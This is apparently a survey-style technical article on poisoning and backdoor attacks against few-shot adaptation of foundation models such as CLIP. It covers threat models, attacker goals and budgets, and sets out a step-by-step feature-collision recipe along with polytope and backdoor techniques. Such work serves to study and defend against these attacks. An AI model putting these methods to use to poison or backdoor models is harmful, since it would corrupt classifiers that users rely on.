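# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on few-shot adaptation of foundation models: threat models and attacker capabilities

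## How a pretrained model is adapted from a few labelled examples

A foundation model is a neural network that its developer pretrains on a very broad body of data and that other people then adapt to their own tasks. In few-shot adaptation, they use only a handful of labelled examples. This is often enough for a classification task because the model already learned in pretraining how to turn a photograph or a passage of text into a useful vector of numbers. Relying on so few examples also creates a security problem. If five photographs represent a class, an attacker who tampers with one has altered a fifth of the image data from which the classifier learns that class. The attacker may want to lower accuracy, cause a specific error, or plant a hidden response to trigger later.

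An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. Pretraining moves the embeddings of related inputs close together, so the model can classify a new input by finding which embeddings are near its own. In most attacks on few-shot adaptation, the attacker tries to move an embedding to the wrong place or give it the wrong label.

### Matching images and graphs to text

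The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, which did not have to be sorted into classes. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every text embedding (1 when two vectors point the same way, lower as they diverge). A batch of N pairs gives N² similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. The training loss falls as those N similarities rise and the other N² − N fall.

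A classifier comes almost free with such a model. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a heron", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding t_c for class c. The image encoder turns a new image into an embedding f. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the score of each class is the cosine similarity

score_c = f · t_c

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. This is zero-shot classification: it uses no labelled images at all. The wording of the sentence matters, since a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, has cranes that fly and cranes that build). On ImageNet the template "A photo of a {label}." gained Radford and colleagues 1.3 percentage points over the name alone.

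Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *GraphCLIP*, applied the same method to text-attributed graphs, which are graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers linked by citations. Because graphs do not come with captions, they sampled a small subgraph around each node, wrote it out in a markup language, and had a large language model, Qwen2-72B, summarise it. A graph transformer takes the subgraph's links and the embeddings of its nodes' texts as input, and averages its outputs into a single vector. Training moves that vector towards the embedding of the matching summary, updating only the graph side and keeping the text encoder frozen.

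Zero-shot classification then works as in CLIP, with sentences such as "This paper belongs to {class}". GraphCLIP reached 70.19% accuracy without any labels on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles from outside the domains in its pretraining data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats CLIP and GraphCLIP as one family because both have two encoders and one shared space, and it applies the same few-shot classifiers and threat model to both.

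### What the labelled examples change

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples, so an attacker has none to poison. Users still collect labelled examples because classifying from class names alone works poorly on specialised material. On a dataset of satellite images, for instance, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a simple classifier trained on one labelled image per class.

The labelled examples form the support set, and the inputs that the adapted model must then classify form the query set. A C-way K-shot task has C classes and K labelled examples per class, so its support set holds C × K examples. Adaptation methods differ in what they compute from these examples, and the difference that matters to an attacker is which values in the classifier the support set can change.

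The simplest method trains nothing. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class by its prototype, the average embedding of its support examples:

p_c = (1/K) · (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_K)

where f_1 to f_K are the embeddings of the K examples with label c. A query goes to the class with the nearest prototype. With squared Euclidean distance, this rule is the same as a linear classifier whose weights for class c are 2p_c and whose offset is −p_c · p_c. The effect of tampering is easy to read off. Every example has weight 1/K, so if an attacker moves one embedding by some vector, the prototype moves by that vector divided by K. Embeddings of length 1 can lie at most a distance of 2 apart, which caps the damage from one example at 2/K. At K = 5 that is 0.4, which is a lot when classes lie close together. (Some defences replace the plain average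 with a trimmed one that discards extreme values.)

A linear probe trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's embeddings. Each class has a weight vector w_c, which gives an embedding f the score f · w_c, and training adjusts these vectors to fit the support labels. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an example affects the weights more when the classifier's error on it is larger, so a tampered example that fits badly has more effect than a clean one that is already classified correctly. A plain probe also ignores the class names. In the *LP++* experiments (Huang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2024), it averaged 36.1% accuracy over 11 datasets with one image per class, against 58.9% for zero-shot CLIP, and caught up only with more images.

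Adapters keep both sources of information. The plainest version blends each class's prototype with its text embedding:

p_c(λ) = λ · p_c + (1 − λ) · t_c

The ratio λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the labelled images get. Poisoned images can change the first term but not the second.

Tip-Adapter keeps the support examples separate instead of averaging them. In the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, a cache stores the embedding and the label of each one, and the score of class c is

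score_c = α · Σ exp(−β(1 − f · f_i)) + f · t_c

where the sum runs over the support examples i with label c. The exponential is 1 when a support embedding coincides with the query's and shrinks as they move apart, at a speed that β sets. One poisoned example can therefore add up to α to the score of a query right next to it while hardly touching the rest, and no division by K dilutes it. Zhang and colleagues recommend a large α where the new task is far from the pretraining data. That advice is sensible for accuracy, but it means that the tasks which most need labelled examples also give them the most weight. A variant, Tip-Adapter-F, goes on to train the stored embeddings while leaving the labels as they are. If a label is wrong, it stays wrong.

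LP++ is a linear probe with the text put back in. Its score is

score_c = f · (w_c + α_c · t_c)

and it learns both the weights w_c and the text multipliers α_c from the support set. With one image per class it averaged 63.4% on the same 11 datasets, well above zero-shot CLIP. The text embedding t_c itself stays fixed, but its multiplier does not: training starts α_c from the average similarity between the support images of class c and the class sentence. Poisoned images can thus change how much the text counts.

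Linear probes are now more accurate than the prototype–text blend. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot methods on ten datasets and five pretrained models. Even with the unfair advantage of having λ chosen on the test labels, the blend scored on average 1.5 points lower than LP++ and 1.9 points lower than CLAP, another linear probe that uses the text embeddings. The paper also points out that many published settings were chosen using held-out labels or the test set itself (where the original Tip-Adapter searched α and β), so older accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

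Prompt learning changes the text prompt and leaves the images as they are. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced CoOp, which replaces the words around the class name with trained vectors, by default 16 of them with 512 numbers each. The vectors need not correspond to real words, and all classes can share one set or each can have its own. Both encoders stay frozen, but the training signal passes back through the text encoder to reach the vectors. Poisoned images therefore train the text side in CoOp, whereas a poisoner cannot reach it in a blend. With 16 images per class, the gain over hand-written prompts averaged about 15 points and exceeded 45 on satellite images. Huang and colleagues measured about 17 hours for CoOp on ImageNet, against two seconds for LP++. CoOp also needs access to the inside of the text encoder, whereas LP++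 needs only embeddings.

GraphCLIP has its own form of prompt learning, which freezes both encoders and trains a vector added to the subgraph's node features. Adapting a model with very few examples can make it worse, even when the examples are clean. When Zhu and colleagues used two older graph-prompt methods to fit GraphCLIP to WikiCS with one example per class, it scored 69.8% and 69.4%, slightly below its 70.2% with no examples.

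Some recent methods do modify the encoder. ProLIP, from *CLIP’s Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*, fine-tunes the last matrix of the image encoder and penalizes deviation from its pretrained values. A poisoned support set can therefore change the embedding of every input image, including clean queries.

Meta-learners predate CLIP and are trained on simulated adaptation tasks. Snell and colleagues had no general-purpose encoder to start from, so they trained their own in episodes. In each episode, they drew some classes at random, picked a few examples of each as a support set and others as queries, computed prototypes from the support set, and updated the encoder according to its errors on the queries. On new classes from miniImageNet, a small benchmark cut from ImageNet, this method reached 68.2% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks. All the trained parameters are in the encoder,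 and a new support set changes only the prototypes. Ravi and Larochelle instead trained a second network to produce the updates to a classifier. In their method, the support set changes the classifier's weights at test time, and any poison in it passes through the learned update rule.

The table counts what each method trains on a 5-way 5-shot task. For CLIP it assumes the ResNet-50 version, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers.

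| Method | What the support set changes | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | nothing | 0 |
| Prototypes | five averages | 0 |
| Linear probe | five weight vectors | 5,120 |
| Tip-Adapter | the cache of 25 embeddings and labels | 0 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | the cache, whose embeddings then train | 25,600 |
| LP++ | five weight vectors and five text multipliers | 5,125 |
| CoOp, shared prompt | 16 vectors beside the class name | 8,192 |
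| GraphCLIP prompt | one vector added to node features | length of one node feature |
| ProLIP | last matrix of the image encoder | size of that matrix |
| Prototypical network | five averages (the encoder trained earlier, on other classes) | 0 |

### One task, from 25 images to a prediction

For example, a birdwatcher wants to sort photographs of five species of waterbird. She downloads five pictures of each, which makes a 5-way 5-shot task with a support set of 25. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and averaging the embeddings by species gives five prototypes. When she adds a new photograph of a heron, the encoder embeds it, and the classifier takes the dot product of that embedding with each prototype. Each dot product equals the average similarity between the new photograph and the five support pictures of that species.

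Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarities to the five heron pictures are 0.80, 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81, an average of 0.80. The similarities to the egret pictures are 0.74, 0.76, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.77, an average of 0.75, and the other three species have lower averages. Heron has the highest average, so the prediction is heron, which is correct.

An attacker who has this heron photograph could alter the first egret picture so that it still looks like an egret but has the same embedding as the photograph. The picture's similarity to the photograph would rise from 0.74 to 1.00, which would raise the egret average to 0.802 and change the prediction to egret. The attacker would have altered only one picture in 25, and its label would still be correct.

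The text embeddings would have helped. Suppose the new photograph scores 0.28 with the heron sentence and 0.24 with the egret sentence, and λ is one third, close to the average of the best ratios in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Ignoring the rescaling of the blended vectors to length 1, heron now scores 0.453 and egret 0.427, so the attack fails. A second egret picture altered in the same way raises egret only to 0.443, but a third raises it to 0.460 and flips the prediction. This protection depends on the class names, and it nearly disappears where the two sentences score alike, as they may on satellite images or rare species.

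### Where an attacker can get in

The birdwatcher's classifier depends on several things that other people made, and an attacker can interfere with any of them.

- Pretraining data. The attacker slips tampered image–text pairs into the data from which the developer trains the encoders. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, credit work led by Carlini with the first such attack on CLIP.
- The released encoder. The attacker takes a finished encoder, fine-tunes it maliciously and passes it on. BadEncoder is an attack of this type, and it needs a large amount of additional data.
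- The support set. The attacker alters some of the few labelled examples, or their labels, before the user adapts the model.
- A supplied prompt. The user gets learned prompt vectors from a third party, who has trained them to misbehave. Bai and colleagues assume that this party has 16 images per class to train on.
- The test input. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters the photograph that it has to classify.

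Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, which includes the pretraining data and the support set. Tampering with only the test input is evasion. Supplying a malicious encoder or prompt is strictly neither, since the victim receives a finished component and the attacker need not touch the victim's data. Backdoor attacks resemble evasion in that the attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to test inputs. But the trigger relies on a response that was planted earlier, and a backdoor planted through the training data is a poisoning attack.

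Support-set poisoning is the main subject here, and the other four entry points serve as comparison. In one respect it requires the least of the attacker, who doesn't need to reach the model's developer or publish a component that people will download. Lai and colleagues note that users often gather their task data from varied and possibly untrustworthy sources, and Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, likewise describe a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet. The attack still assumes access to the support set, and Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have none when the set is small and comes from a trusted source. A birdwatcher who uses her own 25 photographs, for example, has closed this entry point but not the other four.

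## What the attacker wants: lower accuracy, one chosen error, or a hidden trigger

An attacker with access to the birdwatcher's 25 pictures may want to make her classifier less accurate overall, to make it get one particular photograph wrong, or to leave it working well until a certain pattern appears in a photograph. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) call these indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Other papers call the indiscriminate kind an "availability attack".

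All three goals lead to optimisation problems of the same form. The attacker chooses a poisoned support set D′ that the budget allows, and the victim then fits a classifier h to D′. The attacker doesn't control the fitting, so choosing D′ well requires predicting the classifier it will produce. Researchers call this problem bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside another. For prototypes, the inner problem only requires computing an average, but for CoOp it is a whole training run, which the attacker usually has to approximate.

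### The three goals as objectives

Let L(h(x), y) be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer for input x gets further from label y. An indiscriminate attacker chooses D′ to

maximise the average of L(h(x), y)

over test inputs x with true labels y. The measure of success is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy after poisoning. Lu and colleagues tested this goal on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, using a linear probe on a frozen encoder that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The clean probe reached 93.03%. They then added poisoned images equal to 3% of the 50,000 clean ones, and accuracy fell to 53.68%. However, the poisoned images were meaningless noise, which anybody looking through the data would have thrown out. When the same method had to keep the images close to real photographs, accuracy only fell to 88.63%. A general loss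 of accuracy is also easy to notice if the user has some trusted images to test on, though a person with five pictures per class may not want to spare any.

A targeted attacker has a test input x_t in mind, along with a class y_p that the classifier should give it, and chooses D′ to

minimise L(h(x_t), y_p)

while leaving other predictions alone. The attack succeeds if h(x_t) = y_p. This is stricter than causing any error at all, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out, although with two classes it comes to the same thing. The usual measure is the share of attempted targets on which the attack succeeds.

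That average can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, repeating each one eight times with a network trained from scratch and 1% of the training set poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. The hard targets tended to be photographs that clean networks had classified correctly throughout training. A success rate averaged over randomly chosen targets is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work on the one photograph the attacker cares about.

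A backdoor attacker chooses D′ and usually also a trigger t, in order to

minimise the average of L(h(x + t), y_p) + L(h(x), y)

where x + t is the test input x with the trigger added. The first term makes triggered inputs go to the attacker's class, and the second keeps the classifier accurate on everything else. Each term has its own measure: attack success rate for the first and clean accuracy for the second. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, found that six existing backdoor methods could not do well on both at once when they had only a 5-way 5-shot support set to work with.

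"Attack success rate" means different things for targeted attacks and backdoors, and researchers seldom explain the difference. A 90% rate for targeted attacks means that nine in ten separate attacks, each with its own poisoned data, succeeded. For a backdoor, it means that a single poisoned classifier gives the wrong answer on nine in ten triggered inputs.

### What each attacker needs besides the support set

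What the attacker needs also depends on the objective. Only the targeted attacker must know a particular test input, because only the targeted objective contains one. The indiscriminate attacker can estimate the average loss on any images similar to the test images, and Lu and colleagues assume a validation set for this. The backdoor attacker can also use arbitrary images. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP's pretraining data in which the poisoner puts the trigger on random images and pairs them with captions of the chosen class.

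Only the backdoor attacker must be able to alter test inputs, because the other two objectives involve unaltered ones. This can be a serious obstacle. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can send emails that end up in the filter's training data, but can't add a trigger to the competitor's emails. The same problem arises with a face recognition system at a staffed security desk.

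In practice, a targeted attacker may not need to know the exact test input. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) crafted poisons from several photographs of one object, and the attack worked on 49.56% of the photographs of that object that it had not used. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, also target a group of images. In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in new, unaltered photographs while still recognising Biden. These attacks are still targeted, because the attacker has to know whose face or which object matters, but their target is better defined as a chosen set of inputs than as one test input. If the set grows to include every input in the task, the goal becomes indiscriminate. Lai and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to change either one prediction or as many as possible.

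A backdoor attacker may not always have to add a trigger to the input. The attack in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses concepts in the image, such as "Engine" or "Headlight", as triggers. Many ordinary photographs already contain a headlight, so the attacker may only have to choose a suitable photograph or wait for one.

### Feature collision

Most targeted attacks on few-shot classifiers are based on feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced. The attacker alters one training image so that its embedding nearly matches the target's, and relies on the classifier to treat the two alike. This avoids the bilevel problem because the attacker doesn't model the victim's training. The altered egret picture in the birdwatcher's example was a perfect feature collision.

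1. The attacker picks the target t, which is the photograph to be misclassified, and a base image b from the class where t should end up. Here t is the heron photograph and b is an egret picture.
2. Starting from x = b, the attacker works out how a change to each pixel would move the embedding f(x), and takes a small step that brings f(x) closer to f(t).
3. The attacker then pulls the image back towards the original by replacing x with (x + λβb) / (1 + λβ), where λ is the size of the step and β says how much it matters that x still looks like b.
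4. Repeating these two steps gives an image that approximately minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖². Shafahi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 repetitions.
5. The image goes into the training data. A person who checks it sees an egret, so the label is correct and the poison is clean-label.
6. Training fits the classifier to that label, which means assigning "egret" to a point in the embedding space that almost coincides with t. The unaltered heron photograph then tends to get the same answer.

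In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, an image network from 2015, to tell dogs from fish. They used 900 clean training images of each and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, and it always worked. The poisoned classifiers gave the wrong answer a median probability of 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by just 0.2 points on average. The poisoned image rotated the boundary between the classes by about 23 degrees.

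The perfect score depended on the last layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801), which let it fit every label, including the poison's. Xu and colleagues later tried feature collision on a frozen ResNet-18 with 2,500 training images in ten classes, of which 1% were poisoned. The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the easiest targets and 1.2% of the hardest. A linear probe on a few-shot support set looks more like the first case, since it has hundreds or thousands of weights per class and perhaps 25 images. It will usually fit all of them unless the user regularises it strongly.

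Feature collision is much less effective when the encoder trains along with the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues found that training then changed the network's early layers until the poison's embedding returned to its own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. They needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

### One budget, several classifiers

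Even a perfect collision may not change the prediction, because classifiers use their support sets differently. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number. Five "cat" examples lie at 0, five "dog" examples lie at 10, and the test input, a dog, lies at 6. An attacker who wants the answer "cat" can move some of the cat examples but can't change their labels.

The table shows the predictions of four classifiers. The first assigns the label of the nearest support example, and the second takes a majority vote among the nearest five. The third compares the distances to the two prototypes, which the table lists with the cat distance first. The fourth is a linear probe, an unregularised logistic regression trained to convergence, and its number in the table is the boundary below which it predicts "cat".

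| Cat examples moved | Nearest example | Nearest five | Prototypes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | dog | dog | dog (6 against 4) | dog (5) |
| one to 6 | cat | dog | dog (4.8 against 4) | cat (8) |
| two to 6 | cat | dog | cat (3.6 against 4) | cat (8) |
| three to 6 | cat | cat | cat (2.4 against 4) | cat (8) |
| one to 30 | dog | dog | cat (0 against 4) | cat (7.8) |

One collision is enough to make the nearest-example rule misclassify the test input. With prototypes, the same poison only moves the cat average from 0 to 1.2, which is 4.8 away from the test input. The dog average is still closer, at 4 away, so the answer remains dog. A second collision moves the cat average to 2.4 and changes the answer to cat.

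But the attacker can also fool the prototype classifier with one example that doesn't collide with the test input. A cat example at 30 moves the cat average to 6, where the test input is, and any position between 10 and 50 would also work. This doesn't change the nearest-example classifier's prediction, because the poison is 24 away from the test input. The effect of one poisoned example therefore depends on the classifier and on where the attacker places it, so an attacker who knows only the encoder can't tell which attack to use.

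The attacker can't move an example to 30 if the user scales all embeddings to length 1, as CLIP's own classifier does, but could poison both classes instead. In one of their attacks, Wang and colleagues moved examples of the wrong classes towards the test input and made examples of the true class unlike it. On the line, moving one cat example to 6 and one dog example to 15 puts the cat average 4.8 away from the test input and the dog average 5 away, so the answer becomes "cat".

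The number of examples the attacker must move also depends on the target. If the test input were at 9, well inside the dog region, the attacker would have to move all five cat examples onto it to fool the prototype classifier. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that some targets are harder to attack than others.

### The polytope attacks and tests on current encoders

Feature collision may not transfer between encoders, because two images that collide in one may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by surrounding the target with several poisons. Its Convex Polytope attack looks for poisons whose embeddings have a weighted average equal to the target's, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. A linear classifier's score for such an average is the same weighted average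 of its scores for the poisons, so if it prefers "egret" for every poison, it must also prefer "egret" for the target. Because no poison has to coincide with the target, the attacker has more room for error when the victim's encoder is unknown. Zhu and colleagues reported success rates of over 50% on unknown encoders with 1% of the training set poisoned.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier gives the poisons the intended label. A linear probe that fits all its support examples meets this condition, but a prototype classifier may not. In the example on the line, the prototype classifier labels the cat example at 6 as a dog, so the attack fails.

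Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that Convex Polytope stops as soon as the target is just inside the surrounding shape, where a small difference between encoders can put it outside again. Their Bullseye Polytope attack gives every poison the same weight, which places the target near the middle. Using equal weights also removes a slow search for them. Crafting five poisons took about 17 hours on a graphics processor with Convex Polytope, and Bullseye Polytope was 11 to 12 times faster. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the frozen ResNet-18, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the hardest targets and 94.7% of the easiest, far more than feature collision. *MetaPoison* (2020) instead approximated the bilevel problem directly, which made clean-label attacks work on networks that the victim trains from scratch.

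These attacks date from before CLIP, and there is less evidence on current encoders. Wang and colleagues ran feature collision against prototypes and linear probes on CLIP and on DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, and found that both classifiers could withstand only a small number of poisoned images. But they set the penalty for visible changes to zero because they wanted to compare their defence with the strongest attack. The experiment therefore shows that collisions work on these encoders, but not how often they work when the image must still look normal. They do illustrate one case in which a single altered picture, indistinguishable by eye from the original, causes a dog to be classified as a cat.

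Feature collision is a way of building poison, and attackers can use it for different goals. Lu and colleagues used a version of it for indiscriminate attacks. They first computed which poisoned embeddings would ruin the probe, then searched for realistic images with those embeddings. At the same 3% budget, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.50%, compared with 88.63% for the direct method under its constraints. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) plants a backdoor in speech classifiers by making correctly labelled recordings collide with recordings from another class that carry the trigger. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) aims collisions at the frozen CLIP or BLIP encoders inside reward models, which score generated images to steer the training of an image generator.

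The most recent results on large vision-language models come from a different technique. Jian and Yang attack the stage of training where the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. They alter the images slightly so that this gradient lines up with the one that would make the model answer wrongly about the target images. The answers and preferences remain correct, and nobody has to add a trigger later. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on up to 98% of target images. The attack used far more data than a few-shot support set contains, but the result suggests that newer encoders don't naturally resist small changes to correctly labelled images.

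### When the attacker owns the data

The attackers defined so far tamper with other people's data. Photographers can also tamper with their own pictures, either to find out who trains on them without permission or to make them useless for training.

A photographer could plant a backdoor in published pictures to detect whether a classifier was trained on them. If a suspect classifier gives the planted answer to triggered photographs much more often than other classifiers do, it probably learned from those pictures. Liu and colleagues mention this use for few-shot data. This use fully meets the definition of a backdoor attack, including the need to alter inputs later, because the photographer must be able to send triggered photographs to the classifier.

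Prevention is harder to classify. The best-known method produces "unlearnable examples": the owner adds a little noise to every picture so that a model associates the noise with the label and learns little about the birds. Lu and colleagues count this as an indiscriminate attack with an unlimited number of poisons (though a popular version did little against their frozen encoders). Yet the owner minimises the training loss rather than maximising any loss, choosing noise that leaves the model nothing to learn from the real content of the picture.

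It still makes sense to call this attack indiscriminate, because the owner wants low accuracy on new photographs and would measure success by the accuracy drop. Attackers often optimise a convenient substitute for their real goal. Feature collision, for example, minimises a distance between embeddings, and its formula contains neither a classifier nor a label. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by the behaviour it is meant to produce than by the formula used to craft the poison.

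None of this depends on who is in the right. Liu and colleagues call anyone who creates a backdoor an attacker, which they say is for convenience. The word is harmless in a threat model, but here the "victim" may have copied the pictures without paying for them. A birdwatcher who paid for the altered pictures gets the same damaged classifier as one who copied them, and a defence that removes poisoned examples protects both.

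## How many examples the attacker controls and how far each may be changed

The damage an attacker can do depends on how many examples the attacker controls and how far each may be changed from its original. In the birdwatcher's example, one altered egret picture out of 25 was enough to change the prediction, and it still looked like an egret. Papers report these two parts of the attacker's budget in such different ways that a figure like 3% or 0.05 can describe a strong attack in one paper and a weak one in another.

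### Counting the poisoned examples

An attacker can add examples to the victim's data or replace ones already there. The difference matters in a small support set, although *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020), an early paper on attacking meta-learners, mentions inserting and modifying training samples together. If the attacker adds a sixth picture to a class of five, the poison has a weight of 1/6 in the prototype and all five genuine pictures remain, whereas replacing a picture gives the poison a weight of 1/5 and leaves only four genuine ones. In the earlier example on the line, adding a cat example at 6 instead of moving one there would shift the cat average to 1.0, not 1.2.

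Replacement suits few-shot tasks better than addition does. Wang and colleagues assume it because the user decides how many examples each class gets. If the birdwatcher wants five egret images, a poisoned one she downloads replaces a clean one. Addition suits large collections, and Lu and colleagues use it in their experiments. They measure the poison as a percentage of the clean data, so 3% means 1,500 poisoned images added to 50,000 clean ones (2.9% of the mixture), and 100% means half the mixture is poisoned.

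The limit can also apply to the whole support set or to each class. In what Wang and colleagues call a Group Attack, the attacker may alter up to T support examples in any classes. In an Individual Attack, the attacker may alter up to T examples in each class, or C × T across C classes. With five classes of five examples each and T = 2, the attacker can alter two examples in a Group Attack and ten in an Individual Attack. An attacker who could alter any ten examples would be more dangerous than one limited to two per class, because they could alter every example in two classes, while the per-class limit leaves three genuine examples in each.

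Lai and colleagues limit the attacker to T examples in total. Guarantees usually treat each test photograph separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of T examples to get each one misclassified. In practice, the birdwatcher downloads one support set and classifies hundreds of photographs with it, so the same T examples have to work against all of them. Lai and colleagues therefore also calculate a guarantee for an attacker who must use the same T examples against every test input.

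Researchers often report the number of examples an attacker controls as a percentage, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) does for every attack it covers. For a support set, a percentage means little unless the paper also gives the size of the set. The table shows what percentage of a support set a single image makes up.

| Task | Pictures in the set | One picture as a share of the set | One picture as a share of its class |
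|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 5-way 5-shot | 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 5-way 10-shot | 50 | 2% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 16-shot | 16,000 | 0.006% | 6.25% |
| CIFAR-10, full training set | 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The effect of poisoning on a prototype classifier depends on the share of the class that is poisoned, rather than the share of the whole set. If the birdwatcher adds a sixth species to her task, one poisoned egret picture falls from 4% of the set to 3.3%, but it shifts the egret prototype just as much. In her original task, a budget of 3% would not let the attacker poison even one picture.

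The same percentage can also cover very different numbers of images. In one experiment, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, poison 20% of the examples in every class. That would be five pictures for the birdwatcher. A support set in their benchmark can hold 500 images, so 20% can be as many as 100.

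### Changing inputs and changing labels

Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both let the attacker change the input and label of each controlled example without limit. Control over labels adds nothing when inputs are unrestricted, because an attacker who wants a heron photograph labeled "egret" can swap it for the picture in an example that already has that label.

Relabelling uses more of the attacker's budget under both papers' rules, because every class must still have K examples after the attack. Relabelling one heron as an egret would leave four herons and six egrets, so the attacker would also have to relabel an egret as a heron, which uses up two examples of the budget.

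Control over labels becomes valuable when the attacker must keep inputs close to their originals. A clean-label attacker then has to alter an egret image so that it still looks like an egret but the encoder represents it like a heron, whereas a dirty-label attacker can simply label a heron image as an egret.

### Two ways to measure a change

A norm turns the change to an image into one number. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and an ordinary image file stores each one as a level from 0 to 255.

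The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. Under a limit of 8/255, the attacker may shift each of the 150,528 values by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The l2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm lets the attacker change a few values by a large amount or many values by a tiny amount.

Image size affects the two norms differently. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker uses the full 8/255 everywhere. The l2 length of the change is then

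(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

The same calculation gives about 1.7 for a 32 × 32 image, which has only 3,072 values. Two l2 limits can therefore be compared only if they apply to images of the same size.

Lai and colleagues also study an attacker who can change T examples, each by an l2 length of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this length corresponds to 25.5 levels. The attacker could shift one value by 25 levels, or 650 values by one level each, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. (If the values run from −1 to 1, the allowance is half as large.) Nobody would see such a change. But changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 produces an l2 length about 120 times as large, so a guarantee for a radius of 0.1 does not cover attacks of that size. For those, the user needs the basic guarantee, which holds for any change to the T examples.

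### The pixel scale behind each epsilon

Papers usually call the l-infinity limit epsilon, and its size depends on the scale of the pixel values. Jian and Yang set it to 8/255 in their attack on vision-language models, which implies a scale from 0 to 1. Oldewage and colleagues use 0.05, 0.3 and 1.0 in different experiments, on a scale from −1 to 1. That scale is twice as wide, so a change of 0.05 covers 2.5% of it.

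Epsilon can be read in two ways in the paper. According to the appendix, an epsilon of 0.1 allows a change of 10% of the range, which is 0.2 on the paper's scale. But the algorithm limits every change to epsilon itself, which would be 0.1. The table converts the limits to the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

| Limit | Paper | Levels, if the algorithm is right | Levels, if the appendix is right |
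|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Jian and Yang | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | Oldewage and colleagues | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 0.3 | Oldewage and colleagues | 38 | 77 |
| 1.0 | Oldewage and colleagues | 128 | 255 |

The 0.05 limit is either slightly stricter than 8/255 or considerably looser, depending on how it is read. The algorithm is probably the better guide to what the experiments did, but only the code could confirm this. Oldewage and colleagues describe 0.3 as mostly imperceptible and acknowledge that tampering at 1.0 would be obvious. Even on the smaller reading, 0.3 allows nearly five times the change that 8/255 does, and most people would probably notice it in a patch of clear sky.

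### What a person would notice

A norm limits how far a poisoned image may be from the original, which the victim has usually never seen. The birdwatcher can only judge whether a downloaded picture looks like a normal photograph of an egret, so in that respect a norm limit is stricter than it needs to be. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes thousands of values, many by a lot, and nobody would notice. An attacker could also use an entirely different egret photograph.

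The norm limit is too loose in other respects. Noise that is invisible among feathers may be visible against still water, even though its norm is the same. A norm limit on the image also doesn't restrict changes to the label, so an unaltered image of a heron labelled "egret" counts as a change of zero.

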